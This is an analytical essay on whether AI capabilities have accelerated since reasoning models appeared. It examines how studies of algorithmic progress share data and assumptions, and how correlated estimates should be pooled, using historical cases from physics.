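A change of method can't explain a break in a series that uses one measure throughout. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, is close to being such a series. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The new trend line starts 4.7 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

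Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a tougher test. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to one that shoots off to infinity, and scored each by how well it predicted the capabilities of models up to six months ahead. On three of the four capability measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, with the reasoning line about two to three times as steep. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the break is better established than the exact rate.

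The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, which developers haven't trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. I think progress has really accelerated on the tasks developers target, but it's unclear how widely that acceleration extends.

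One of the three measures is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of software task, timed on skilled people, that a model completes half the time. People have attacked this ruler from two sides. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizon moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike drops out of the rate. (One bias is still untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be off as well.)

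Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a problem that does affect rates. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This unevenness can create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one. Here it probably hides one, because models crossed the easy range mostly in 2023 and 2024, which inflates the early trend and makes the later speed-up look smaller than it was.

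### Twice as fast at Anthropic?

The strongest claim of recent acceleration is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The measured ratio on Anthropic's own version of the capability index is 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analysis choices give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

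The ratio falls to 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. Extending the second period to late July, when Claude Opus 5 failed to beat Fable 5, lowers the ratio to 1.5. The best score from any company rose 15 points a year and then 18, or 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic led in early 2024, trailed by three points in September 2025 and led again by June 2026, so part of its speed-up was catching up.

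Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If so, software has to explain it. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that because compute kept its old pace, software progress must have sped up more than overall progress did, perhaps by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

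If compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 10×, effective compute grows 50×. Doubling that pace on a log scale means 2,500× a year, so with compute still growing 5×, algorithms would have to improve 500×. With METR's lower ratio of 1.4 instead of 2, they would have to improve 48×. Both figures are far above the original 10×, but they assume that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which nobody has established for models this recent.

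Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a separate METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Averaging across a break

From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the capability index rose by an average of 11 points a year. It rose more slowly than that before reasoning models and has risen faster since, and the average would be a poor forecast for 2027.

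Weighting by precision makes the problem worse. Suppose developers release models at a steady pace, and the models scatter equally around the trend in every year. The variance of a fitted slope then falls with the cube of the time covered, because a longer record contains more models, spread over more time. An eight-year study therefore gets 64 times the weight of a two-year study. If the rate changed two years ago, the two-year study is the only one that measured the current rate, and it gets 1.5% of the weight.

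Fitting one line to everything does something similar. If the rate changed after a fraction f of the record, the slope gives the new rate a weight of

(1 − f)² (1 + 2f)

If the growth rate changes three quarters of the way through evenly spaced data, a single exponential trend fitted by least squares gives the new rate a weight of only 16%. An analyst with eight years of data, in which progress ran at 3× a year for six years and 10× a year for the last two, would report 3.6× a year. Resampling the models wouldn't help much, because most resampled datasets contain the same break in the same place.

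Adding a hidden error doesn't fix this, because the random-effects model assumes that the offsets are unrelated to date. Each extra study of the old period therefore pulls the average further toward the old value. Before pooling, it is worth plotting the estimates against the middle year of their data. If the offsets line up by date, the analyst should drop the studies from before the break and accept the wide error bar of a short record.

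That error bar still leaves out the next break in the trend. For example, a careful forecaster in February 2025 could have extended Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, which would have reached 143.7 points by June 2026, with a 95% range of roughly 6 points either side. The best model scored 162.5, about 19 points above the line. Widening the range by a factor of 1.9, as for physical constants, would still have left that score well outside it. A factor of 4.1, as for national populations, would have been enough.

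## Which AI estimates share data or assumptions?

In 1929 Raymond Birge calculated Planck's constant in six ways, and the results agreed well. Their weighted mean was 6.547 ± 0.008, in units of 10⁻²⁷ erg-seconds. Today's value is 6.626, which is higher by about ten times the stated error. The methods drew on quite different physics: atomic spectra, the ionisation of mercury vapour, X-rays, the photoelectric effect and two laws of heat radiation. But each method also needed the charge of the electron, as Grégis points out, and Birge used the same value, which was 0.7% too low, in all six.

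### One wrong charge in six methods

Atomic spectra give the Rydberg constant, R, which theory links to the other constants:

R = 2π²e⁵ / (h³c² × (e/m))

Here c is the speed of light and e/m is the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, which physicists measured separately. With the other three quantities held fixed, h varies as e^(5/3), so a 1% error in e causes an error of about 1.7% in h.

Birge used e = 4.770 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. Today's value is 4.803, which is 1.0070 times as large. Raising that ratio to the power 5/3 gives 1.0116, and 6.547 × 1.0116 is 6.623. Correcting e alone closes about 96% of the gap to the true value. In the ionisation method, h is proportional to e, so the same correction to e raises the result from 6.560 ± 0.015 to 6.606, which is 1.4 stated errors below the true value.

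Birge knew that all six methods depended on e and allowed for it in the final error. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* lists the 1929 value of e with an error of 0.1%. The Rydberg method uses e to the 5/3 power, so this produces an error of 0.011 in h, which is the whole error Birge stated for that method. Every method uses e to at least the first power, so averaging them can't bring the error below about 0.007. Birge's final error of ±0.008 was reasonable given the stated error of e, but the real error of e was nearly seven times larger.

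Robert Millikan's oil-drop value for the electron's charge was wrong because he used an inaccurate value for the viscosity of air. He calculated each drop's size from the speed of its fall, then its charge from the drag on it. Both steps use the viscosity, so the calculated charge varies as viscosity to the power 3/2, and an error of about 0.4% in the viscosity was enough to spoil the result. According to NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, Millikan relied almost entirely on one student's measurement of the viscosity, and the student had made a subtle experimental error.

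Millikan (1930), in *The most probable 1930 values of the electron and related constants*, reviewed the evidence again and gave e as 4.770 ± 0.005 and h as 6.547 ± 0.011. Someone counting publications would have seen two leading physicists agree on h to four digits.

Physicists found the error by using a method that didn't depend on the viscosity of air. They divided the charge needed to deposit one mole of silver from a solution by the number of atoms in a mole, which gives the charge of one electron. They got the number of atoms from X-ray measurements of crystals, and the result was 4.8021 ± 0.0009. When physicists put a corrected viscosity into Millikan's data, the two methods agreed. But a new technique didn't always give a new answer. One X-ray result from 1928 in SciPython's list is 4.774, the same value Millikan published in 1917.

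### What the AI studies have in common

Several AI studies with quite different methods use the same inputs. The table lists the data that each study of algorithmic progress reports using.

| Study | Compute or cost data | Measure of ability | Fitted form | Authors' institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Each model's parameters and training data | Perplexity on three standard texts | Scaling law with terms for date | Epoch AI, MIT |
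| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Epoch AI's compute estimates | Epoch AI's benchmark collection | Ability linear in log compute, slope from three LLaMA families | Epoch AI, Google DeepMind |
| MIRI (Scher) | Epoch AI's compute estimates, some corrected | Artificial Analysis index | Lines through the cheapest models | MIRI |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Epoch AI's compute estimates | METR time horizon | Log horizon linear in log compute, slope from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | MIT, METR |
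| Gundlach and colleagues, inference prices | Artificial Analysis prices, Epoch AI's hardware trend | Epoch AI's benchmark hub | Log price against score and date | MIT |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | Their own training runs, dated with Epoch AI's compute trend | Error in predicting text | Power laws in compute | MIT |

Three of the six studies take training compute directly from Epoch AI, and two more use one of its trends to get a yearly rate. The 2024 paper uses neither, but Epoch AI staff wrote most of it.

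Errors in a shared database don't affect every study equally. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because Epoch AI's compute estimates for a couple of small models were wrong. Those errors would have had little effect on the main Rosetta Stone analysis, which follows the models that led in ability when they came out. Scher then checked the models that most affected the trend lines and corrected some of the estimates by hand. This check mostly catches understated compute, because models with overstated compute rarely reach the trend lines.

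Estimates can also share a data provider without using the same data. Scher and the inference price study by Gundlach's team both use Artificial Analysis, but Scher uses its ability scores and the price study uses its price records, so an error in one dataset needn't affect the other.

The Llama 3.1 models are a more serious overlap. Ho and colleagues convert their capability score C into a METR time horizon with a fitted formula, exp(3.69C − 4.58), which explains 85% of the variation in log horizons. In their data, the slope of C against log compute is 0.12 within the Llama 3.1 family, and multiplying by 3.69 gives a slope of 0.44 for the log of the time horizon. Whitfill's team got 0.454 using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Both slopes come partly from the same few models, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

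Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same body of text, so the larger ones had relatively little data per parameter. Whitfill's team adjusted for this with a published scaling formula, while the Rosetta Stone analysis used the unadjusted compute figures. If the Llama 3.1 models are unusual in some other way, the resulting error affects both studies. Without Llama 3.1, the central Rosetta Stone estimate would drop from 6× to a little over 4× a year.

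The studies share authors too. Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote the 2024 paper, both Gundlach papers and the Mertens study of 809 models. Anson Ho led two of the studies in the table and wrote the newsletter review. Shared authors don't create an error by themselves, but they tend to bring the same definitions and expectations. The Rosetta Stone paper cites its agreement with earlier estimates as a reason to trust its simple model, and Whitfill's team notes that its result closely matches the 2024 one. This is a mild form of what Lawrence described to Birge, since a method looks sound when it returns the expected number. The pressure to match earlier estimates can't be very strong, because Scher published 60× when the expected figure was 3×.

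Summary judgements add no new data. Scher's overall guess of 20× a year is based on the existing literature and the trend lines, and Ho's best guess of 10× in the Epoch AI newsletter is based partly on Scher's work. Averaging these guesses with the studies behind them counts the same evidence twice. The 2–6× range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from the 2024 paper alone. Some analyses of whether AI could rapidly improve its own software also start from that paper's 3×, so their conclusions aren't evidence for that figure.

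### Capability growth divided by a slope, minus compute growth

The estimate by Whitfill and colleagues shows most clearly how an error in one quantity becomes an error in another. They start from the assumption that a model's time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C. If the relationship is a power law, then

log Y = constant + γ (log A + log C)

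where γ is the *elasticity*, the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. Taking the yearly growth of each side and rearranging gives

growth of log A = (growth of log Y) / γ − growth of log C

The estimate of γ requires models that differ in compute but not in algorithms, so it uses the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Most of its 30 data points are time horizons converted from benchmark scores. The Llama models were also run on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually runs them. A single slope of 0.454 fits both families well. The growth estimates for Y and C use the non-Chinese models that had both a METR time horizon and an Epoch AI compute estimate.

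A is estimated to grow about 3.5× a year, or 1.265 a year in natural log terms. The 95% interval is 1.9× to 37×, or 0.667 to 3.614 in log terms. It extends much further above the estimate than below it because the formula divides by γ, so a somewhat smaller γ makes the result much larger.

METR originally reported that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is growth of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, so effective compute grows about 13.7× a year. Algorithmic progress of 3.5× then implies that training compute grew about 3.9× a year. Suppose someone runs the same calculation with a different figure for compute growth:

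| Compute growth assumed | Algorithmic progress that results | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.6× | 13.7× |
| 3.9× | 3.5× | 13.7× |
| 5× | 2.7× | 13.7× |
| 6× | 2.3× | 13.7× |

If the compute figure is too high by some factor, the algorithmic rate comes out too low by the same factor. Their product doesn't change, because it depends only on the time horizons and γ. A forecaster who multiplies the two rates and treats their errors as independent therefore overstates the uncertainty in their product.

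Mixing sources causes a worse problem. If a forecaster multiplies this study's 3.5× for algorithms by the 5× compute growth on Epoch AI's dashboard, effective compute appears to grow 17.5× a year, but the time horizons support only 13.7×. After five years, the forecast is too high by a factor of about 3.4. A forecaster who prefers 5× for compute should use 2.7× for algorithms to match the time horizons.

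The formula also explains a large disagreement. The Llama 3.1 slope in the Rosetta Stone analysis implies algorithmic progress of 20× a year, nearly six times Whitfill's result, although the two slopes are almost the same. The difference comes from how fast ability grew in each dataset. Whitfill's data begin in 2019, while the Rosetta Stone scores cover mainly recent models and imply that time horizons grew 7.6× a year, doubling about every four months. Putting 7.6× into Whitfill's formula, with γ and compute growth unchanged, gives about 23×. The two estimates therefore differ mainly because they cover different periods.

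### Errors that move several rates together

The Rosetta Stone formula has the same structure. Its rate of algorithmic progress is the growth of the capability score divided by k, minus the growth of log compute. In effect, Scher's trend lines also subtract compute growth, because they track how the compute of successive models changes at a fixed score.

If Epoch AI's estimates overstated training compute by a further 20% each year, compute that really grew 4.2× a year would appear to grow 5×. Scher would report algorithmic progress of 16× a year instead of 19×, the Rosetta Stone analysis 6× instead of 7.2×, and Whitfill's team 3.5× instead of 4.2×. The slopes γ and k would hardly change, because the models in a family come out at about the same time. All three algorithmic rates would be too low by about the same factor, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the error.

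*Correlation* measures how closely two errors move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (always in the same direction). Errors in Whitfill's estimate are negatively correlated with errors in compute growth, but the strength of the correlation depends on how uncertain the compute trend is. The interval from 1.9× to 37× implies a standard error of roughly 0.33 orders of magnitude a year. If the uncertainty in compute growth is only 0.029, as Epoch AI's resampling gives for notable models, the correlation is about −0.1 and hardly matters. If the real uncertainty is closer to 0.11, the gap between 3.9× and 5×, the correlation is about −0.3. Most of the remaining error comes from γ, which does not cancel when the forecaster multiplies the rates.

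Estimates of inference efficiency also depend on hardware estimates. For open-weight models on the price frontier, the price of a given score on a set of hard science questions fell 4.6× a year. Gundlach and colleagues divided that by Epoch AI's hardware trend to estimate that inference efficiency improved 3.2× a year. They took the trend to mean that a fixed level of computing performance gets 30% cheaper each year, so they divided by 1/0.7, or 1.43. But according to the title of Epoch AI's page, performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, and dividing by 1.3 would give 3.5×. The newer purchase-weighted figure of 1.49 would give 3.1×. These differences are small compared with the study's interval of 1.5× to 6.8×, but a forecaster who multiplies 3.2× by a different hardware trend counts some of the gain twice or leaves some out.

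While measurement errors in compute and algorithms move in opposite directions, the real rates probably rise and fall together. Whitfill's team assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, and that experiments need compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Let A be the level of algorithmic progress, E the compute spent on experiments, λ how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth of log A settles at λ/β times the growth of log E. One estimate puts this ratio at about 0.95 for OpenAI. Under this model, halving compute growth also halves algorithmic progress, so the time horizon grows half as fast. A 2025 forecast applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections and put the arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 rather than 2029.

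The model may exaggerate the slowdown because it leaves out the possibility that AI systems do the research themselves with little extra compute. Allowing for the work of human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by 45%. A forecaster who simulates many possible futures should give the measurement errors opposite signs, but also let slower compute growth slow algorithmic progress.

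### Experiments and laboratories' own figures

Gundlach and colleagues come closest to an independent check because they trained the models themselves, so errors in Epoch AI's database can't affect their measurement of how much more compute an LSTM needs than a Transformer at the sizes they tested. Their results, extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute, give the Transformer an advantage of about 77×. Ho's team attributed 60× to the same change in a 2024 paper, and another set of estimates from 2025 gives 20–50×. This agreement is stronger evidence than the match between the two Llama slopes because the estimates rest on different data.

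The yearly rate from Gundlach's team is less independent than the experiments behind it. To convert gains at different scales into gains per year, the team assumed that compute grew 4.1× a year, which is Epoch AI's trend for notable models. Because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, assuming faster compute growth raises the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. The efficiency of the mixture-of-experts models relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year if compute grows 4.1× a year, and about 75% if it grows 5×. Overestimating compute growth therefore raises this rate but lowers the rates from Scher, Whitfill and the Rosetta Stone analysis, so averaging the two kinds of estimate would cancel part of the error.

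Experiments can share assumptions with other experiments too. The Transformer's scaling exponent in this study, 0.093, is within the 0.092 to 0.106 range that another group found, and Gundlach's team cites the match as a reason for confidence. But both groups used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into chunks. The Chinchilla scaling study, which used a different tokenizer and different data, found 0.154. Gundlach's team also took its figure for mixture-of-experts designs from the literature and knew the total it was trying to explain, the 22,000× from the 2024 paper. The study's raw comparisons are therefore better independent evidence than its extrapolated total.

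Companies' internal figures don't rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates, because the companies know how much compute their own runs used. In principle, these are the most valuable independent numbers, but outsiders rarely see how the companies got them. Amodei's guess of 4× a year, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, starts from the 1.68× a year that his former team published in 2020. Amodei raised the figure because he thought progress had sped up since then, and he linked to another published estimate. Readers can't tell how much of the 4× comes from Anthropic's private experience and how much from papers already in the table. If the guess includes some gains from hardware, as Byrnes suspects, it also overlaps with compute growth.

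METR's assessment of Anthropic is better documented, but its scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, so it shares the index's assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability. Its main result is a ratio between two periods, which can show that progress sped up but not whether algorithms improve 3× or 10× a year.

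## How should estimates that share data be pooled?

An ordinary weighted mean treats every estimate as independent evidence, so it overstates precision when several studies draw on the same database. Analysts can correct for this if they know how strongly the studies' errors are correlated. If they don't, they can use cruder methods that avoid that problem.

### How many independent estimates a set is worth

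Take n estimates of one quantity, each with standard error σ, and suppose that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If n estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding estimates shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below ρσ². Birge faced such a limit in 1929, when all six of his methods for estimating Planck's constant used the same value for the electron's charge.

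Independent estimates would give a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the *effective number of estimates*, the number of independent ones that would carry the same information:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 2 estimates | 6 estimates | 20 estimates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 10 |
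| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Six studies whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.7 independent studies. Averaging them cuts the error to 76% of a single study's, compared with 41% for six independent studies. Adding a hundred more studies with the same correlation would still give the equivalent of fewer than two independent studies.

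Decision analysts worked out how to pool dependent expert opinions. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, derived the pooled distribution for normally distributed errors and found it quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reached a similar result for experts who give probabilities, although in some cases the equivalent number can only be bounded.

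Sometimes an analyst can calculate ρ from the overlap itself. Suppose two studies apply the same method to samples of n₁ and n₂ AI models, with m models in both, and their errors come only from which models happened to be in the samples. If each study reports an average, the correlation is

ρ = m / √(n₁n₂)

Two studies of 100 models with 60 in common have a correlation of 0.6, and together they provide as much information as 1.25 independent studies. This calculation is approximate for growth rates, because a model at the start or end of the record affects the slope more than one in the middle. It also leaves out shared assumptions, which can make the true correlation much higher.

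### Weights from a covariance matrix

Real estimates have unequal errors, and some pairs overlap more than others. To handle this, the analyst puts all the errors in a *covariance matrix*, V. Each study's variance sᵢ² goes on the diagonal, and the entry for each pair of studies is ρᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ. Among all weighted averages whose weights add up to 1, one has the smallest variance. Statisticians call it the *best linear unbiased estimate* (BLUE), and its weights are

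w = V⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀV⁻¹**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The variance of the result is 1/(**1**ᵀV⁻¹**1**). With no correlations, this is the ordinary weighted mean. Lyons, Gibaut and Clifford (1988), in *How to Combine Correlated Estimates of a Single Physical Quantity*, applied the formula to particle physics, where one experiment often produces several estimates from much the same data.

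For two estimates with s₁ smaller than s₂, the weight on the less precise one is

w₂ = (s₁² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

The numerator falls to zero when ρ equals s₁/s₂, and beyond that point the weight is negative. Here is an invented case, with one study that puts algorithmic progress at 0.7 ± 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 5×, and another at 0.9 ± 0.2, or 8×:

| Correlation ρ | Weight on the less precise study | Pooled rate (OOM) | Standard error | Yearly factor |
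|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.74 | 0.089 | 5.5× |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.725 | 0.097 | 5.3× |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 5.0× |
| 0.8 | −33% | 0.63 | 0.089 | 4.3× |
| 0.95 | −75% | 0.55 | 0.057 | 3.5× |

In the last two rows, the pooled rate is lower than both studies' rates. As Lyons and colleagues explain, strongly correlated estimates are likely to be on the same side of the truth, with the more precise one closer to it. At a correlation of 0.8, if the precise study's estimate is 0.1 too high, the other is 0.16 too high on average. So when the imprecise study gives the higher rate, as it does here (0.9 against 0.7), both are probably too high and the best guess is below 0.7.

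The zero weight at ρ = s₁/s₂ also makes sense. Suppose one study uses 160 models and another applies the same method to 40 of them. The overlap formula gives a correlation of 0.5, and the larger study's error is half the smaller one's, so the smaller study gets no weight. This is reasonable because it adds no information to the larger study. Lyons and colleagues describe a second analysis of the same data that introduces extra noise, and its weight is also zero.

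Correlation changes the test for conflict too. The matrix version of χ² is

χ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)(V⁻¹)ᵢⱼ

and for N estimates the expected value is still N − 1. Two independent estimates that each have an error of 0.1 and lie 0.2 apart differ by 1.4 combined standard errors, which is unremarkable. With a correlation of 0.8, the same gap is 3.2 standard errors. People tend to find it reassuring when two analyses of one dataset "agree within errors", but they ought to agree much better than that.

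The hard part is estimating the entries in the matrix. Lyons and colleagues had four estimates of the lifetime of a charmed particle, a short-lived particle that they tracked in a bubble chamber. Each estimate came from a different method, and the methods used overlapping sets of decays. The team simulated the experiment 100 times, with the same number of decays in each overlap as in the real data, ran all four methods on every simulation, and measured how the results varied together. AI researchers could do much the same with a shared database by repeatedly drawing models at random and running every study's method on each draw. This would measure the correlation that comes from shared models, but it would miss any that comes from a shared assumption, because the assumption would be the same in every draw.

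Lyons and colleagues warn that two estimates can get large weights of opposite sign when their errors are similar and their correlation is close to 1. A small mistake in the covariance matrix, or a small bias in one estimate, can then move the pooled estimate far from the true value.

### Peelle's puzzle

In 1987 R. W. Peelle circulated a memorandum at Oak Ridge National Laboratory about a seemingly absurd average. Two experiments measure the same quantity and get 1.5 and 1.0. Each result has an independent error of 10%, and the two share an error of 20%. Their least-squares average is 0.88 ± 0.22, which is below both measurements.

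The independent errors are 0.15 and 0.10, and the shared errors are 20% of each measurement, or 0.30 and 0.20. This gives variances of 0.1125 and 0.05 and a covariance of 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. The correlation is therefore 0.8, above the threshold of 0.67 where one weight turns negative. The weights are −0.24 and 1.24.

The trouble is in the shared errors. If both experiments used, say, the same faulty calibration factor, it raised or lowered them by the same percentage of the true value, which is one number. The calculation took 20% of each *measured* value instead, so the measurement that happened to come out low got a smaller shared error and too much influence. Dorigo (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Ordering*, gives the size of the distortion when the shared error is a fraction s of each measured value:

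result = m / (1 + s²H)

Here m is the weighted mean and H is the χ² for the gap between the measurements, both calculated using only the independent errors. For Peelle's numbers, m is 1.15, H is 7.7 and s is 0.2, so the pooled estimate is 1.15/1.31 = 0.88. The more the measurements disagree, the lower the pooled estimate, even though a percentage error common to both cannot be the reason they disagree.

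Neudecker, Frühwirth and Leeb (2012), in *Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle*, trace the problem to improper estimates of the covariance matrix. They calculate the shared error as a percentage of a single common estimate of the quantity. The shared error is then the same size in both measurements and no longer affects the weights, so the average is 1.15 ± 0.24. If the independent errors are also set to 10% of that estimate, the two measurements count equally and the average rises to 1.25 ± 0.28. Lyons and colleagues had met a related problem in their particle lifetimes. The error on a lifetime is proportional to the lifetime, so a method whose result was low by chance would also have had a small error and gained weight. They adjusted the matrix to prevent this.

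In some experiments, 0.88 is correct. *Probabilistic interpretation of Peelle's pertinent puzzle and its resolution* (Hanson, Kawano and Talou, 2004) describes a hypothetical one in which a background signal grows steadily while the apparatus runs. The researchers subtract this background from both readings, and it is 1.5 times as large at the first reading as at the second. If they have misjudged how fast it grows, the resulting errors in the two readings are in a ratio of 1.5 to 1, and the larger reading then helps to show how wrong the background estimate was. *Defense of the Least Squares Solution to Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle* (2011) adds that if the matrix is right, the truth lies outside the range of the two measurements about 80% of the time. In its simulations, when the first measurement was the higher one, the truth was below both of them 57% of the time, which is only somewhat better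 than guessing.

An average outside the range of the data may be a mistake or a real correction, depending on how the shared error arises. When that is unknown, Hanson and colleagues suggest averaging the probability distributions from the two models, which gives 1.04 ± 0.30, a wider uncertainty than either model gives alone.

Working with logarithms avoids the puzzle when a shared error multiplies the quantity, because on a log scale the error becomes the same offset for every study. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, an earlier primer by D'Agostini, likewise distinguishes a shared offset, which leaves the best fit unchanged and only widens its error, from a shared scale error, which can bias the fit.

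Taking logarithms is not always enough for AI trends. Some studies, like that of Whitfill's team, divide the growth in ability by a slope to get the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOM). If two studies borrow the same slope and it is 20% too low, both overstate the number of OOM by 25%. Suppose, using Peelle's numbers, they find 1.5 and 1.0 OOM a year (32× and 10×), with independent errors of 10%. A careless calculation that scales the shared error to each study's own result would give 0.88 OOM a year, or 7.6×, which is lower than either study found. Scaling the shared error to one common value instead gives 1.15 OOM, or 14×.

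### When nobody knows the correlation

Many analysts who can't measure a correlation set it to 100% and call the choice conservative. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, show that this is often wrong. In the invented example above, the standard error is largest at a correlation of 0.5 and nearly halves by 0.95, so the supposedly cautious assumption gives the smallest standard error in the table.

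The pooled error for two estimates is largest at ρ = s₁/s₂, where the result is the more precise estimate with its own error. If two studies overlap heavily and nobody can say by how much, it is therefore cautious to use the more precise one and ignore the other. Physicists already tend to do this when they analyse one dataset twice, publishing the more precise result and keeping the other as a cross-check.

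Assuming a 100% correlation is safe when the shared error is small compared with the independent ones, since no weight can then turn negative. For other cases, one rule of thumb from Valassi and Chierici is to drop estimates with negative weights one at a time, starting with the most negative. Another is to take each source of error separately and cap the covariance between two studies at the smaller of their variances from that source. They call this "onionization", after the layered pattern it leaves in the matrix.

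One test of these rules uses four invented measurements: 95 ± 18, 144 ± 45, 115 ± 21 and 122 ± 25. The first three share two sources of error, and one of those sources, an uncertain background, makes up most of the error on the 144.

| Treatment of the shared errors | Combined result | Weight on the 144 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% correlated | 101.3 ± 12.8 | −12% |
| 100% correlated, with the 144 dropped | 108.2 ± 13.4 | – |
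| Covariances capped | 109.2 ± 13.1 | 2% |
| No correlation | 110.1 ± 11.5 | 7% |

The standard error hardly changes between the first three rows, but the central value moves by up to 8 units. With full correlation, the calculation in effect uses the 144 to measure the background and correct the other results for it. This is valid only if the background affected all three experiments in exactly the same way, which Valassi and Chierici doubt. An analyst who tries a range of correlations should therefore check for changes in the central value as well as the error bar.

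Engineers who build robots face the same difficulty, because machines pass estimates to each other and lose track of which ones came from the same sensor. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that treating such estimates as independent gives overconfident results, and recommends a method called *covariance intersection*. For two estimates of one quantity, the analyst chooses a number ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

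1/s² = ω/s₁² + (1 − ω)/s₂²

x = s² (ωx₁/s₁² + (1 − ω)x₂/s₂²)

The ordinary weighted mean has the same form, but with ω and 1 − ω both replaced by 1. It therefore adds the information in the two estimates, while covariance intersection averages it. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. The pooled variance would be 0.5 if they were independent, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

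If each input's own error is correct, the method never understates the pooled error, whatever the correlation and whatever ω the analyst picks. According to *State Estimation* (2026), the method is pessimistic because it cannot use any independent information the estimates contain. With a single quantity, the variance is smallest when all the weight goes on the more precise estimate, which again means using the better study.

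Covariance intersection is more useful when each study estimates several quantities together. Covariance matrices then replace the variances, and the analyst picks the ω that minimises the total variance or the determinant of the pooled matrix. Suppose one study estimates the growth of training compute to within 0.05 OOM a year and the rate of algorithmic progress to within 0.2, and another study has these errors reversed. The best ω is one half by symmetry, and the pooled error is about 0.07 for both rates, whereas each study alone has an error of 0.2 for one of them.

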